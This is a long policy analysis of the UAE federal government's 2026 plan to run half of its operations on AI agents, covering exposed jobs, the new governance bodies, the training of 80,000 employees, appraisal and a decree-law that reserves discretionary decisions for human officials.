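Exceptions take up more staff time than the table suggests. If only 55 laptops arrive, an agent can notice the shortage and write to the supplier, but an official would probably decide whether to accept the delivery, pay less or cancel the contract. One dispute like that can take longer than several ordinary purchases. Staff also still have to unpack and test the laptops, which an agent can't do.

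### Which occupations are most exposed

The criteria from June and the purchase example both suggest that procurement and accounts clerks, HR administrators, call-centre and counter staff and junior IT support workers are most exposed, because they spend much of the day collecting information, checking it against rules and passing it on. This is an inference from the kind of work they do, and the government could still keep these employees and change their duties.

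FAHR's count of Emirati staff gives a very rough idea of how many people this might affect. Nearly three in ten appear to have administrative jobs. Some of those employees surely do work that agents handle badly, and the figure leaves out foreigners and specialists in exposed fields such as accounting.

Tax auditors and policy analysts are harder to classify. Reading and comparing may take up most of their week, and an agent could do much of that work. But they also make judgements that others may challenge, and the government could easily use more audits and better analysis.

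Teachers, nurses and inspectors who visit sites look least exposed, since their main work happens in person. AI will still affect their preparation and paperwork. In September the Cabinet reviewed a programme to train 22,000 teachers and educators to use AI to support tasks such as assessment and lesson planning. That could give teachers more time with their pupils, or lead to larger classes.

### New work for employees

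Agents also create work. Someone has to review what they do, take over the cases they cannot finish and correct them when a rule changes. The selection criteria imply that procedures will have to be documented too. Agents need written procedures and current data, but in many offices only the staff who carry out a procedure know all of it. They are the obvious people to write it down, though they may be reluctant if they suspect the agent will replace them.

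Officials also want ordinary employees to build agents. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs has launched a prize for its three best agents, the Presidential Court is setting up its own version, and in September the ministerial council reviewed plans for internal competitions. An accounts clerk who builds a good invoice agent might move into a better job, but there will be fewer such jobs than clerks because one agent can serve many offices.

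New recruits may find it harder to learn the job. A junior procurement officer usually learns by handling simple purchases, which teach her what a normal offer looks like and when a price is suspicious. If agents handle all of these, she will have to learn some other way before anyone can trust her with difficult purchases or with checking the agents.

### Usage and results by early December 2026

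The official accounts of the May launch, the September Cabinet meeting and the November launch of FedAI give no usage figures for the first four agents, such as how many tax returns the auditing agent has checked or how many hours the procurement agent has saved. The only figures on agents in use in the May launch text come from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which is not a federal ministry or authority. The government planned to review entities' progress with AI at its annual meetings on 8 to 10 November, so officials may have given some results there.

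The November strategy sets more specific targets. The government wants to cut the time needed to complete operations by at least 50 per cent and improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 per cent, Gokulan reported. The article does not give a baseline for either figure.

"Time" is also ambiguous, because it can mean how long a resident waits or how long an official works. If a permit takes ten days because the file sits in a queue for nine of them, an agent could halve the wait without saving officials any work. Residents would benefit, but the shorter wait would not show how many staff the office needs. Judging that would require the government to publish the hours employees spend on each case before and after an agent is introduced.

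On 27 November Sheikh Hamdan, Dubai's crown prince and a UAE deputy prime minister, wrote that the goal was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work, according to Al Bayan. His wording suggests that seven months into the two-year plan, many of the federal government's AI agents were still being tested.

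## How agencies are being reorganised, and what they need to be ready

The government has set up a new chain of command to move AI agents from testing into daily work. It runs from a ministerial council through the National Committee to a team in each ministry or authority. A minister or chief leads each team and is judged on how quickly their organisation adopts agents. Most of the changes announced so far are at the top, and officials have said little about how the departments where most employees work will change.

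### The ministerial council and the National Committee

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which supervises AI projects across the federal government, including some to make public spending more efficient. The council is the former Ministerial Development Council with a new name and a wider role. It was already near the top of government, and it reviews policies and draft laws before they reach the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

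The council deals with both the AI plan and the rules that govern federal employees. At its 1 July meeting, it reviewed the plan's timetable and discussed amendments on government human resources, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). The article gives no details of the amendments and does not connect them with AI agents.

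A National Artificial Intelligence System was due to become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the council and the boards of all federal entities from January 2026, according to Egypt Innovate's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

Mohammad Al Gergawi's National Committee runs the plan from day to day. It was formerly a taskforce, and the state news agency called it an "Executive Committee" in May and the National Committee by 19 June. Officials do not seem to have explained whether it gained any powers as its name changed.

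On 20 May Al Gergawi divided the work into five tracks. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tracks with their leaders and targets.

| Track | Leader | Main target or task |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future | Train 80,000 employees |
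| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for AI | Provide approved systems, secure infrastructure and procedures for adopting agents |
| Operations and institutional support | Maryam Al Hammadi, Secretary General of the Cabinet | Move 50 per cent of internal operations to agentic AI |
| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100 per cent |
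| Government services | Mohammed bin Taliah, Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Move 50 per cent of services to agentic AI |

The accuracy target is hard to interpret. If accuracy means the share of decisions that are right, it can double only where officials now get at least half of them wrong. Al Gergawi may have meant something else, but the report of his speech gives no definition.

Two of the five leaders work in Al Gergawi's own ministry, which should make the tracks easy to coordinate. None of the five heads a ministry that runs schools or hospitals, so the committee depends on the entities to explain how the work is done.

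No track deals specifically with staff numbers or job design. Decisions about merging or splitting departments would probably fall to Al Hashimi's track, since it covers "structures and governance", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*.

### The team in each entity

On 18 May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team led by its minister or chief. The other members are the leaders responsible for services, operations, digital transformation and AI, Dubai Media Office reported. The team sets the entity's targets and indicators.

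Many services cross several departments, so it helps to have the minister in charge. A minister can order the head of licensing to give up a form, which a head of IT cannot do.

The Cabinet's list of team members does not include heads of human resources, though an entity could bring them in as leaders of operations. If it leaves them out, the team could redesign a department's work before anyone has considered what happens to its posts.

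An employee could also get instructions from several places. A procurement officer would still report to her head of department, but the entity's team would decide which of her tasks to convert, and the operations track would be pushing to convert half of all internal operations. If she thinks an agent is making mistakes, she needs to know which of the three can stop it.

### Chief AI officers

The chief AI officer does not run the ministry, even though the government's title for the role is "Chief Executive Officer for Artificial Intelligence" (UAE Government, *Artificial intelligence in government policies*). The role is older than the plan and existed in federal entities by May 2024. That month, Cabral (2024) reported in *New AI chief role in UAE federal units reflects long-term strategy* that experts compared it to the chief data officer, who gets an organisation to collect data consistently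 and maintain its quality.

Chief AI officers are meant to advance the use of AI in government operations, and the government chose them for their expertise in new technology, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025). Under the May framework, each officer presumably sits on their entity's team, with the minister as chair. Officials don't appear to have said whether a chief AI officer can overrule a head of department or halt an agent that a minister wants to launch.

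It is also unclear how many federal entities have filled the post. More than 20 chief AI officers met Sheikh Hamdan in November 2025, but his remarks were largely about Dubai. The city has its own chief AI officers under a separate programme, as Dubai Protocol describes.

### The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data

On 14 June the Prime Minister announced a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports directly to the Cabinet. Al Olama chairs it. The authority can propose laws and policies, set standards for AI, data and government services, and make sure federal entities comply, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. It also manages government data and oversees the design and delivery of digital services.

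A ministry can still choose which of its services to convert. But an agent that needs records from other entities will depend on the authority's rules for sharing them, so the authority will probably make some decisions that ministry IT departments used to make.

The authority takes over the work of three bodies:

- the Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications;
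- the digital government section of TDRA, the telecommunications regulator;
- the Emirates Data Office.

The merger is smaller than it sounds and mainly affects staff in the AI office and one part of TDRA. The Data Office never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a law firm note, and TDRA continues to regulate telecoms.

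The official announcement covers the three bodies' functions but not their employees. *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) also reports a transfer of responsibilities without mentioning staff. The government does not appear to have published terms for moving employees.

Staff moving to the AI authority may well get terms similar to those in an earlier merger. When the government created a federal authority for ambulance and civil defence in 2025, the law provided for a Cabinet resolution to transfer the employees. Their years of service carried over, and they kept their salaries, allowances and pension arrangements until the new authority issued its own rules, according to UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025* (2025). Under similar terms, staff moving to the AI authority would keep their length of service, but their pay would be protected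 only until that authority issued its own rules.

The National Committee remains in place alongside the new authority, and their work overlaps. Bin Taliah's track is converting government services, while the authority oversees the design of digital services. Al Olama leads the technology track, which is supposed to get agents into use, and also chairs the body that checks whether entities follow the rules on AI. Holding both roles could speed up decisions, but it is a weak arrangement for catching an agent that an entity has launched too soon.

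### How ministers and entities are assessed

According to Dubai Media Office, the Prime Minister said in April that the performance of ministers, directors general and entities would depend on their ability to adopt the change, how quickly they apply the new standards, how well they understand new technology, and how well they use AI tools to create new ways of working. Speed is the easiest of these to measure. An assessor can easily check whether a ministry launched its agent on time, but needs to know the ministry well to judge whether the agent improved anything.

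The government has added other pressures to move quickly. It monitored entities during the 90 days they had to launch a first service, and the two bodies closest to the plan's leaders have set themselves targets of 75 per cent. The number of agents is also easy to announce. Al Gergawi said in May that his ministry was running about 140 AI assistants on a platform called GovAI, but that figure doesn't measure how much work they do.

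Suppose a permit office can either add an agent that summarises each application, which takes a month, or spend a year agreeing with two other ministries to halve the number of documents applicants must provide. The second option would probably help applicants and staff more, but the first would give the minister something to report this quarter.

The quick option could even mean more work and longer days for employees, though their jobs would be safe, at least for a while. If the rules still make an officer responsible for everything in the file, a careful officer will read both the summary and the file.

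In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said the 50 per cent target is achievable if it includes "AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", particularly for simple services that many people use. He thought fully autonomous decisions in complex areas would be much harder because of trust and accountability problems.

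The rollout has some safeguards. The April framework makes wider use of agents depend on continuous assessment of their performance and impact. The Cabinet also approved a guide for digital projects that stresses feasibility studies and pilots. In September Sheikh Mansour said the aim was "tangible impact" on efficiency, quality and speed (TAG 91.1, *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*). A decree-law reported in December requires human review of AI systems' decisions and recommendations (The National, *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government*, 2026).

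These measures are better at preventing harmful agents than pointless ones. An agent that summarises files for an officer to check could pass a pilot and satisfy the decree-law while saving no time. The required impact assessment should reveal this, but each entity's team chooses its own indicators, and the minister who leads the team is among those being assessed. The National Committee may apply stricter measures of its own, but it does not seem to have published any, and officials have not described any independent check on whether a service deserves to count.

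### Where the readiness claim comes from

Manish Ranjan, an outside analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly in April that the deciding factor for the plan would be "agentic readiness at the data and process layer, not infrastructure", meaning the state of an organisation's records and procedures. He thought the UAE already had most of the computing capacity it needed.

No UAE official appears to have drawn the same contrast. The closest was Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister and head of the state oil company ADNOC, who said at the May retreat that success relies on strong leadership, organisational readiness and execution speed, according to protocol.dubai.ae. He was describing ADNOC's experience, and he did not play down technology. In the same session he announced a new AI platform for the energy industry.

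Two other officials have made looser versions of the point, though neither compared readiness with computing power. Al Gergawi called the plan a national and strategic undertaking, "not merely a technology project", but did not mention data or procedures. In June, Shamsa Al Falasi of the Presidential Court argued that real change starts with how people think and goes beyond adopting new tools, Aletihad reported.

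The phrase "institutional readiness" predates the plan. In January an opinion article in The National (2026) cited a report on Arab public management to argue that the fastest governments had invested in readiness, data governance and security rather than launching the most pilots. That argument is awkward for a government that gave 50 entities 90 days to launch something.

After the announcement, consultants and journalists took up similar ideas. Lisa Lyons of the consultancy Mercer said agentic AI would spread only where institutions were ready to rethink "workflows, roles and decision-making" (Ibrahim, 2026, *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed*). Mercer advises organisations on their workforces, so it has a commercial interest in this view. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI* identified "institutional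 capacity" as the bottleneck. In September Al Bayan said success depended on employees' ability to understand the tools and manage their results.

Ranjan is probably right about the larger problem, but he may have dismissed infrastructure too quickly. In the same Computer Weekly article, Roushdy warned that a shortage of computing power under national control could slow work on sensitive data. That warning matters more under the November strategy, which aims to keep nearly all agents on secure government infrastructure.

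Survey evidence also only partly supports the claim. In *Industry deep dive*, a survey of the Gulf public sector by the consultancy Roland Berger, 39 per cent of respondents cited risk aversion and resistance to change as obstacles to wider use of AI, 36 per cent cited data trapped in separate departments, and 35 per cent cited fragmented technology. Technical and organisational obstacles were about equally common, and they are hard to separate because departments that never worked together usually bought different systems.

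Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* calls institutional fragmentation the main barrier to government AI. The research it cites, from the business school INSEAD and the technology company Yango, lists fragmented data and weak coordination as two of five persistent barriers.

### What readiness requires, and what it does to posts

On 13 May Sheikh Mansour's council reviewed how ready ministries and federal entities were for agents, according to Aletihad's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development meeting* (2026), which gives no findings. The closest thing to an official definition of readiness is in the June workshop's criteria for choosing operations, some of which Middle East AI News described as readiness measures. They included written procedures and current data, but not computing power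 or staffing.

**Shared data.** An agent handling a housing support application may need the family's income, marriage and property records, which different entities hold. The Cabinet approved two data policies in April, on the day it announced the plan. One makes digital records the official source of core data about government services. Under the other, the government should collect each piece of information once and let its entities share it securely.

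If entities follow these policies, a clerk who checks paper certificates will lose most of that task, with or without an AI agent. Correcting records will become more important. When an income record is wrong, the housing office cannot fix it by asking for a new certificate, because the official record belongs to another entity. Someone at that entity has to correct it quickly, since several agents may be relying on it. Entities will need named people to look after their main records, and housing staff will depend on colleagues in a ministry where their own manager has no authority.

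In April, the Cabinet adopted a code for government services and "zero bureaucracy", which replaces entities' separate approaches with one federal model. The code is meant to simplify procedures and improve service, so it addresses the risk of using AI agents to automate a bad process.

Simplifying procedures can affect posts more directly than the agents do. Many approvals exist because each department wants a chance to object. If a permit needs three signatures and the entity decides that one is enough, two supervisors lose part of their job before anyone installs software. An entity might also merge the departments that receive, check and approve applications into one team responsible for the whole service. That would leave fewer heads of department and make it hard to tell later how many posts were lost because of AI.

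The code and both data policies are about services to the public. They are less useful for the internal operations that make up the rest of the 50% target, such as payroll, purchasing and audit. Approving a policy is also only the first step. Ranjan expected a federal government to need several years to redesign its workflows and policies, but the UAE has allowed two years for the whole plan.

**Clear authority.** Ranjan suggested sorting decisions into those that AI can make alone, those that a person must review and those that a person must lead. In August the National Committee discussed ways of classifying tasks, which may lead to something similar, though ANI's report does not describe the categories. The April decisions do not settle how authority should be divided between AI and people. The May framework puts a minister in charge of each entity's transformation, but a minister cannot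 decide every unusual application.

Somebody lower down needs the power to pause an agent, change its instructions and reverse what it has done. If the IT department gets that power, experienced caseworkers could have to ask technicians for permission to correct a case. If the service's manager gets it, she needs enough technical knowledge to use it. Either way, the manager's job description changes, and her grade may change too if it reflects how many people she supervises.

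To be ready, an agency needs its employees' existing knowledge as well as the training programme. Vasudha Khandeparkar, an AI specialist whom Ibrahim interviewed, said the people who work in a system "know the edge cases", the unusual situations that software tends to miss. But if an agency puts its most experienced caseworkers on the redesign, someone else has to process their cases, and many federal posts are already vacant.

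## How 80,000 employees are to be retrained and appraised

The government plans to teach all 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents, and says their training will count towards promotion and appraisal. By early December 2026 it had described only one course in detail, a 60-hour one for the staff who will train everyone else. It had not said how long most employees' course will last, whether it will end in a test, or what will happen if they do badly.

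### Five categories and one detailed course

The programme the Cabinet approved on 18 May has separate categories for leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and trainers, Dubai Media Office reported. The Cabinet did not say which jobs belong in each. A procurement officer might count as a specialist or as general workforce, and that could determine whether she learns to build agents or only to use them.

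The government also promised a learning platform that uses agentic AI to tailor each employee's training to their role and skills. For example, an accountant who already uses AI every day could skip the basics. The platform may not be ready yet, since Al Bayan still listed its development among the training track's tasks on 27 November.

The Cabinet said it had developed the programme with "leading national universities", but officials seem to have named only one, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Under an agreement signed in May, the university will help train staff at every level and offer executive courses to senior leaders, according to FAHR's *UAE Government announces strategic knowledge partnership with MBZUAI* (2026). FAHR describes the training as hands-on, with employees learning to build, manage and use agents in real government work.

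FAHR plans to prepare 1,000 trainers in four groups of 250, and each group will get 60 hours of training over three months. The trainers learn to find uses for agents and to design, build and govern them. They also learn how to teach and manage change, and they work on projects for government entities, according to FAHR's *Launch of the First Cohort of the Train-the-Trainer Programme for Agentic AI* (2026).

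Each of the 1,000 trainers would have about 79 colleagues to teach, which looks manageable if trainers are distributed in proportion to staff, but they may not be. They come from 50 federal entities, an average of 20 each. Twenty trainers would be plenty for a small regulator but far too few for the organisation that runs the public schools. FAHR's announcement does not explain how it will divide the trainers.

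The official announcements give no course length for the other four categories and mention no certificate for any of the five. General staff will probably get much less than 60 hours. A 60-hour course for all 80,000 would take 4.8 million hours, roughly a year's work for 2,700 people, and the government already has thousands of vacancies.

A short course would fit badly with the official aim of making every employee an expert in agentic AI. FAHR's English text of 3 September describes a more modest aim of giving staff the knowledge and skills to use agentic AI effectively. Al Bayan's Arabic report of the same day still uses the word "experts", so the difference is probably only one of translation, and neither text defines an expert.

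### Whether the programme covers foreign staff

The general training almost certainly covers foreign staff, though no official seems to have said so directly. In April the Prime Minister promised training for all federal employees. However, Ata reported on 27 November that the new partnerships would develop expertise among "Emirati federal government employees", which leaves some doubt.

But Ata's article also gives the target as more than 80,000 employees, while FAHR counts only about 57,000 Emiratis. In May, Aletihad reported, Al Gergawi put the entire federal workforce at 80,000, so the programme will fall well short of its target unless it includes foreigners.

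The word "Emirati" probably comes from the Arabic announcement. The state news agency's text, which Al Bayan carried, refers to "national" talent in some sentences and to federal employees in general in others. A journalist writing in English could easily translate "national" as "Emirati".

The government's general rules on staff training support the same conclusion. The Cabinet replaced its 2012 rules in 2025, and the new ones, contained in FAHR's *نظام التدريب والتطوير لموظفي الحكومة الاتحادية* (2025), set no condition of nationality. But they rely on the federal human resources law for their scope and some of their definitions, so they don't prove it.

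Trainers, however, have to be citizens. Al Gergawi spoke of "1,000 Emirati trainers", and this time the Arabic is just as specific, since the word in Al Bayan's report means "citizen". A foreign engineer can presumably take the training but cannot become one of the 1,000. That could be a problem in schools and hospitals, which still depend on foreign staff, because some of the people who know the work best would not be eligible to teach their colleagues how to use agents for it.

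### Training from companies that sell AI

Nine companies joined the training programme in November: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, AI71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. Neither Ata nor Al Bayan specifies what each company will provide or how many employees it will train. Al Roumi said only that the partnerships would involve training programmes, labs and specialist workshops.

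Several of the nine also sell AI systems to governments. Microsoft and Google Cloud are partners in the FedAI platform, and Microsoft and Google were already helping with the trainers' course in September. These companies have a commercial reason to teach their own products, because an employee who learns to build agents with one company's tools may well favour that company when her office next buys software. Suppliers also have little reason to teach staff to recognise when a simpler change, such as shortening a form, would work better than an agent.

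The courses may still be good, and the government may have chosen the companies properly. Suppliers know their own systems best, and staff need to learn the tools their offices use. Several of the nine companies are direct rivals, so it is less likely that everyone will learn a single product.

FAHR's other partners for the trainers' course include MBZUAI, the Society for Human Resource Management, and Apolitical, a company that runs online courses for public servants. It would be sensible to have a partner that doesn't sell AI systems teach staff how to choose and buy them.

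### How many people have finished

The September and November announcements give no total for employees trained. The first 250 trainers began a three-month course in early September, so they should have finished around early December. Government entities may have trained other staff themselves, but the announcements do not count them.

The larger numbers available, all in the hundreds, are for attendance at the May retreat and the June workshops. Technology companies and MBZUAI helped run seven sessions at the end of one workshop, according to Virgin Radio Dubai. Some people probably attended more than one event, and a day at a workshop is not enough to make someone an expert.

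On 20 May the Prime Minister celebrated new graduates of the Federal Artificial Intelligence Programme, according to protocol.dubai.ae. The Cabinet had approved the training for 80,000 employees two days earlier, so these graduates must have studied under an older scheme.

In 2025 the government made an online course on the benefits and risks of AI compulsory for more than 54,000 federal employees. Within two months 50.5 per cent of those enrolled had finished, according to Farhoud's article *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory*. Apolitical supplied the course and published the article, which is partly an advertisement. If all 54,000 enrolled, about 27,000 finished. They shouldn't count towards the 80,000, because they took a general introduction a year before the new programme existed.

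The Cabinet approved the programme on 18 May 2026. To train 80,000 people by 23 April 2028, the government would need to average about 3,450 a month from the approval date. If hardly anyone had finished by 1 December 2026, it would now need to train about 4,800 a month. New staff would add several thousand people to the total if hiring continued at its 2024 rate.

The first 250 trainers could teach 4,800 employees a month if each took about 19, roughly one class, though most trainers presumably have other work. If the four groups of trainers follow one another, the last group will finish its training around September 2027, leaving it about seven months to teach before the deadline. Teaching 4,800 employees a month seems achievable with a short course, especially an online one. It would be much harder if every employee had to build and test an agent with a trainer's help.

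### Learning on the job

Under the 2025 training rules, a federal employee and her manager agree on a learning plan that is supposed to be 70 per cent learning through work, 20 per cent from other people and 10 per cent formal training. A procurement officer might take an online course, get advice from a trainer in her department, and then do most of her learning by making real purchases with an AI agent.

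She can't start the largest part until her office has an agent to work with. Many federal agents still seemed to be in testing in late November, so staff who train early may forget much of what they learn before they can use it. Each office would ideally train its people shortly before its agent goes into use, but then the pace of training would depend on the rollout. A rush to reach 80,000 employees could easily put training ahead of the rollout.

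The rules also suggest that managers compare an employee's work before and after training, and that entities check whether a team's results have improved. Entities must send FAHR their findings on the effect of the training system. These would be much better evidence than course completion numbers, since an employee can finish a course and go on working as before.

### The same job or a different one

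The announced courses mostly prepare people to do their present jobs with new tools. According to Ata, Al Roumi said the partners would help employees apply agentic AI in their daily work. A tax auditor might learn to check an agent's findings, for example, but would still be a tax auditor. The trainers, and perhaps some technical staff, come closer to having a new occupation, but there will be only 1,000 trainers.

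An employee who loses most of her tasks needs a different kind of training. Suppose an agent takes over the work of a clerk who checks housing applications, and her ministry wants her to visit families and assess their needs instead. She would have to learn to interview people, apply the housing rules to unusual households and recognise a family in trouble. A course on building agents would teach her none of that. She could put these skills in her learning plan, since the 2025 rules allow staff to learn through new assignments. However, the announcements for the agentic AI programme do not describe any courses for people changing occupation.

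AI training can't replace knowledge of the subject, even for employees who stay in the same job. Abdullah Al Falasi, Dubai's government HR chief, said in November that good results depend on how well an employee understands the problem and analyses the output, Al Bayan reported. A new accounts clerk may write excellent instructions for an agent but miss a false invoice that an experienced colleague would spot.

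### Promotion, appointment and appraisal

Under the training track as described in May, training is "directly linked to promotions, appointments, and performance evaluation", according to Aletihad. Aletihad's report does not explain how. An entity could refuse to promote anyone who has not finished a course, treat the course as one achievement among many, or judge employees on how they use agents afterwards.

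A strict course requirement would be the easiest to run and would raise completion rates quickly. Managers would have reason to favor it, since the government judges their ministers partly on how fast those ministers adopt AI. But it would reward attendance. Judging employees on their actual use of AI agents would be a better test of skill, though unfair to those whose offices have no agent yet.

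Training was linked to appraisal before the plan. In September 2025 FAHR told federal entities that the new training rules worked directly with the performance management system (*إطلاق نظام التدريب والتطوير الجديد 2025*, 2025). The plan adds training in AI agents, and skill with them could now affect the careers of people as different as nurses and accountants.

The announcements do not mention exemptions or extra time for older employees. Someone three years from retirement may not care about another promotion, but her appraisal could still suffer. A learning path that starts from her present skills should help if the government rewards progress, but would help less if everyone had to reach the same standard by the same date. Age is only a rough guide to who will struggle, since some older employees will have used AI for years.

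**Specialists.** The 2025 rules partly protect specialists from courses that have little to do with their work. At least 70 per cent of the learning for leaders, supervisors and specialists must focus on specialist skills, compared with 50 per cent for executive staff. For a radiologist, an AI course on reading scans would clearly count towards the 70 per cent, but a general course on building agents might have to fit into the remaining 30 per cent.

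The announcements do not cover failing a course, repeating it or challenging the result, and they do not make failure a reason for dismissal. The most likely consequence is a weaker appraisal or a missed promotion. The 2025 rules require managers to follow up on what their staff have learned and discuss the results with them, so an employee should at least find out what went wrong.

Applicants could also be affected, since "appointments" may include recruitment. A graduate who has already built agents might then have an advantage. But the word could also mean only appointments to senior posts.

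### Dubai's separate productivity system

In August 2026 Dubai announced that it had adopted a single system for measuring workforce productivity, which now covers 32 of the emirate's government entities. The system does not apply to federal employees and is not part of the federal training programme. Dubai also plans to train 50,000 government employees in AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai Launches ‘AI+’ to Build an AI-Ready Government Workforce*. These employees are separate from the 80,000 in the federal programme.

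Dubai's productivity system compares the staff and money that each government entity uses with the services it produces, according to *Dubai rolls out single workforce productivity system across 32 government entities* (Ata, 2026). Neither that article nor the longer Arabic report in Al Bayan mentions scores for individual employees, although The National's *Dubai government to use AI and data to monitor efficiency of employees* (2026) makes the system sound like surveillance of individuals. Dubai began testing the system in 2020, so it is not a response to the federal plan.

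It could still affect people's jobs. Dubai wants to use the results to allocate resources, including staff, so a department that appears to produce little for its size might lose posts even if nobody has scored its employees.

Al Falasi said on 23 November that Dubai was still studying whether to use AI to appraise individual employees. His department had worked on a new appraisal system for about two years, then started again because AI was advancing so quickly, according to Emarat Al Youm's *إنتاجية أدق وخلافات أقل مع المدير* (2026). He thinks AI could record employees' achievements more accurately and so reduce their disagreements with managers.

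Al Falasi also promised that employees would keep the right to appeal, whether an official or an AI system had made the decision. That right will be more useful if employees can see what the system measured. An official who spends a month on one difficult case could look unproductive next to a colleague who closes fifty simple ones, and she would need to know how the system had compared them to challenge the result.

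## What the law reserves for people, and how posts can end

A decree-law that the government announced on 8 December 2026 reserves some federal decisions for people, but it does not appear to protect anyone's job. An employee who loses her tasks to an AI agent must rely on the federal personnel law of 2022, which covers transfers, notice and the end of service.

### The decree-law on AI in federal entities

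The fullest public account of the decree-law is a state news agency report carried by Al Bayan. The law applies to federal entities, their committees, and any outside organisation or person that carries out government work for them, so a company that runs a ministry's call centre would have to follow it. The law does not cover private businesses' own use of AI, or use in the free zones, which have their own business rules.

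The law makes automation easier. When legislators told a ministry to examine applications, they presumably had a human examiner in mind, so a lawyer could have challenged an agent's decision. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that federal entities can now use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without separate amendments to each law. The authority in charge remains responsible for the result, and using AI does not count as delegating its powers.

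Entities that use AI agents take on several duties:

- They must assess and classify the risks before and during use, and check that the system suits the task.
- People must review and oversee what the system produces. How closely they do so depends on the type of use, the risk and how independently the system acts.
- If a system plays a material role in preparing a decision with legal effects for someone, the entity must tell that person, within the limits of secrecy and security.
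- Existing rights to complain, object or appeal still apply, as do the procedures and deadlines in other laws.
- Systems may use data only for an authorised purpose, and entities must prevent unauthorised access.

The state news agency's account doesn't mention penalties, a start date or a law number. Under the UAE constitution, a federal law takes effect one month after publication in the Official Gazette unless it sets another date. The omission of penalties matters more, because a ministry in a hurry may treat a duty as optional if there is no penalty for ignoring it.

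The Cabinet will also issue general rules on how entities use, evaluate and supervise AI, and it can add rules for particular entities, sectors or kinds of work. These rules will probably affect employees more than the decree-law does, because they could determine how many cases an official has to check and who is held responsible for a mistake.

### Tools outside the decree-law

The decree-law exempts AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions, provided it cannot choose a course of action or carry out steps using other tools. The exemption roughly covers chatbots but not agents. Of the government's first four agents, the customer service agent might be exempt if it only finds information for staff, but the technical support agent would not be if it restarts systems by itself.

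Suppose a housing official asks a chatbot whether to refuse an application, then copies its answer into the file. The chatbot may have heavily influenced the decision, but the ministry would probably not have to tell the applicant about it, because the tool only made a suggestion. The official still makes the decision and can be held to account for it, but the exemption makes it harder for the applicant to know what to challenge.

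The exemption also gives entities an incentive to describe the same tool inconsistently. A ministry could call it an agent when reporting progress towards the 50% target, but a source of suggestions when considering its legal duties.

### Decisions that need an official's judgement

Under the decree-law, AI systems may analyse cases and prepare recommendations, but they may not exercise an authority's discretionary powers in its place. A power is discretionary when an official can choose between several lawful outcomes, rather than having to apply the one the rules dictate.

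The federal personnel law, the UAE government's *Federal Law by Decree No. (49) of 2022* (2022), includes both fixed entitlements and decisions that require judgment. An employee whose father dies is entitled to five days' paid leave, so an HR agent could check the records and grant it. The head of an entity may also grant up to 30 days' unpaid leave to an employee with serious reasons. An agent could collect the documents and recommend an answer, but an official would have to judge whether the reasons are serious and make the decision.

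This legal boundary is close to the practical one, since entities already had reasons to automate repetitive work first. A clerk who checks whether an application includes the right six documents has little discretion, so the ban gives her little protection. Her manager, who decides whether to waive a fee for a family in difficulty, is better protected. But the manager's post isn't safe either, because the ban keeps the power to decide with the authority without requiring it to employ any particular number of officials. A ministry could send all its hardship cases to two people and still comply.

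The ban should also help civil servants when a decision is about them. Judging that a new employee has failed her probation takes discretion, so an AI system should not be able to do it alone. If an agent had a material role in preparing the decision, her entity would have to tell her. This is an inference from the law's general scope, since the state news agency's account does not mention personnel decisions.

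### Human review and the April promise

In April the Prime Minister said AI models could act "without human intervention", and the plan aims for autonomous decision-making. According to The National's summary of the decree-law, AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures "need human review". If that means an official must check every result before it takes effect, the government could not keep much of its April promise.

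The state news agency's longer account describes a less strict rule, with review proportionate to the risk and different forms of oversight allowed unless another law expressly forbids an automated decision or action. That exception would make little sense if the decree-law itself banned all automated decisions. An agent can therefore probably decide some cases alone, as long as people oversee it in some way, though the official text could be stricter.

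The table compares five ways to organise the work. The assessments are analysis, and the Cabinet's rules could change them.

| Arrangement | Fits the decree-law? | Fits the April promise? | What the number of reviewers depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official approves every result | Yes | Only for the steps before approval | The number of cases |
| An agent decides routine cases and officials check a sample | Probably, if the risk is low and no other law forbids it | Yes | The size of the sample and the errors it reveals |
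| An agent decides routine cases and passes unusual ones to officials | Probably, if someone also monitors the routine cases | Mostly | The share of unusual cases |
| An agent decides routine cases and officials look only when someone complains | Doubtful | Yes | The number of complaints |
| An agent makes discretionary decisions alone | No | Yes | No reviewers |

If an official approves every result, an office that handles twice as many applications needs about twice as many reviewers. The agent saves preparation time, but careful checking can use up much of the time saved. This arrangement protects the most jobs and raises productivity the least.

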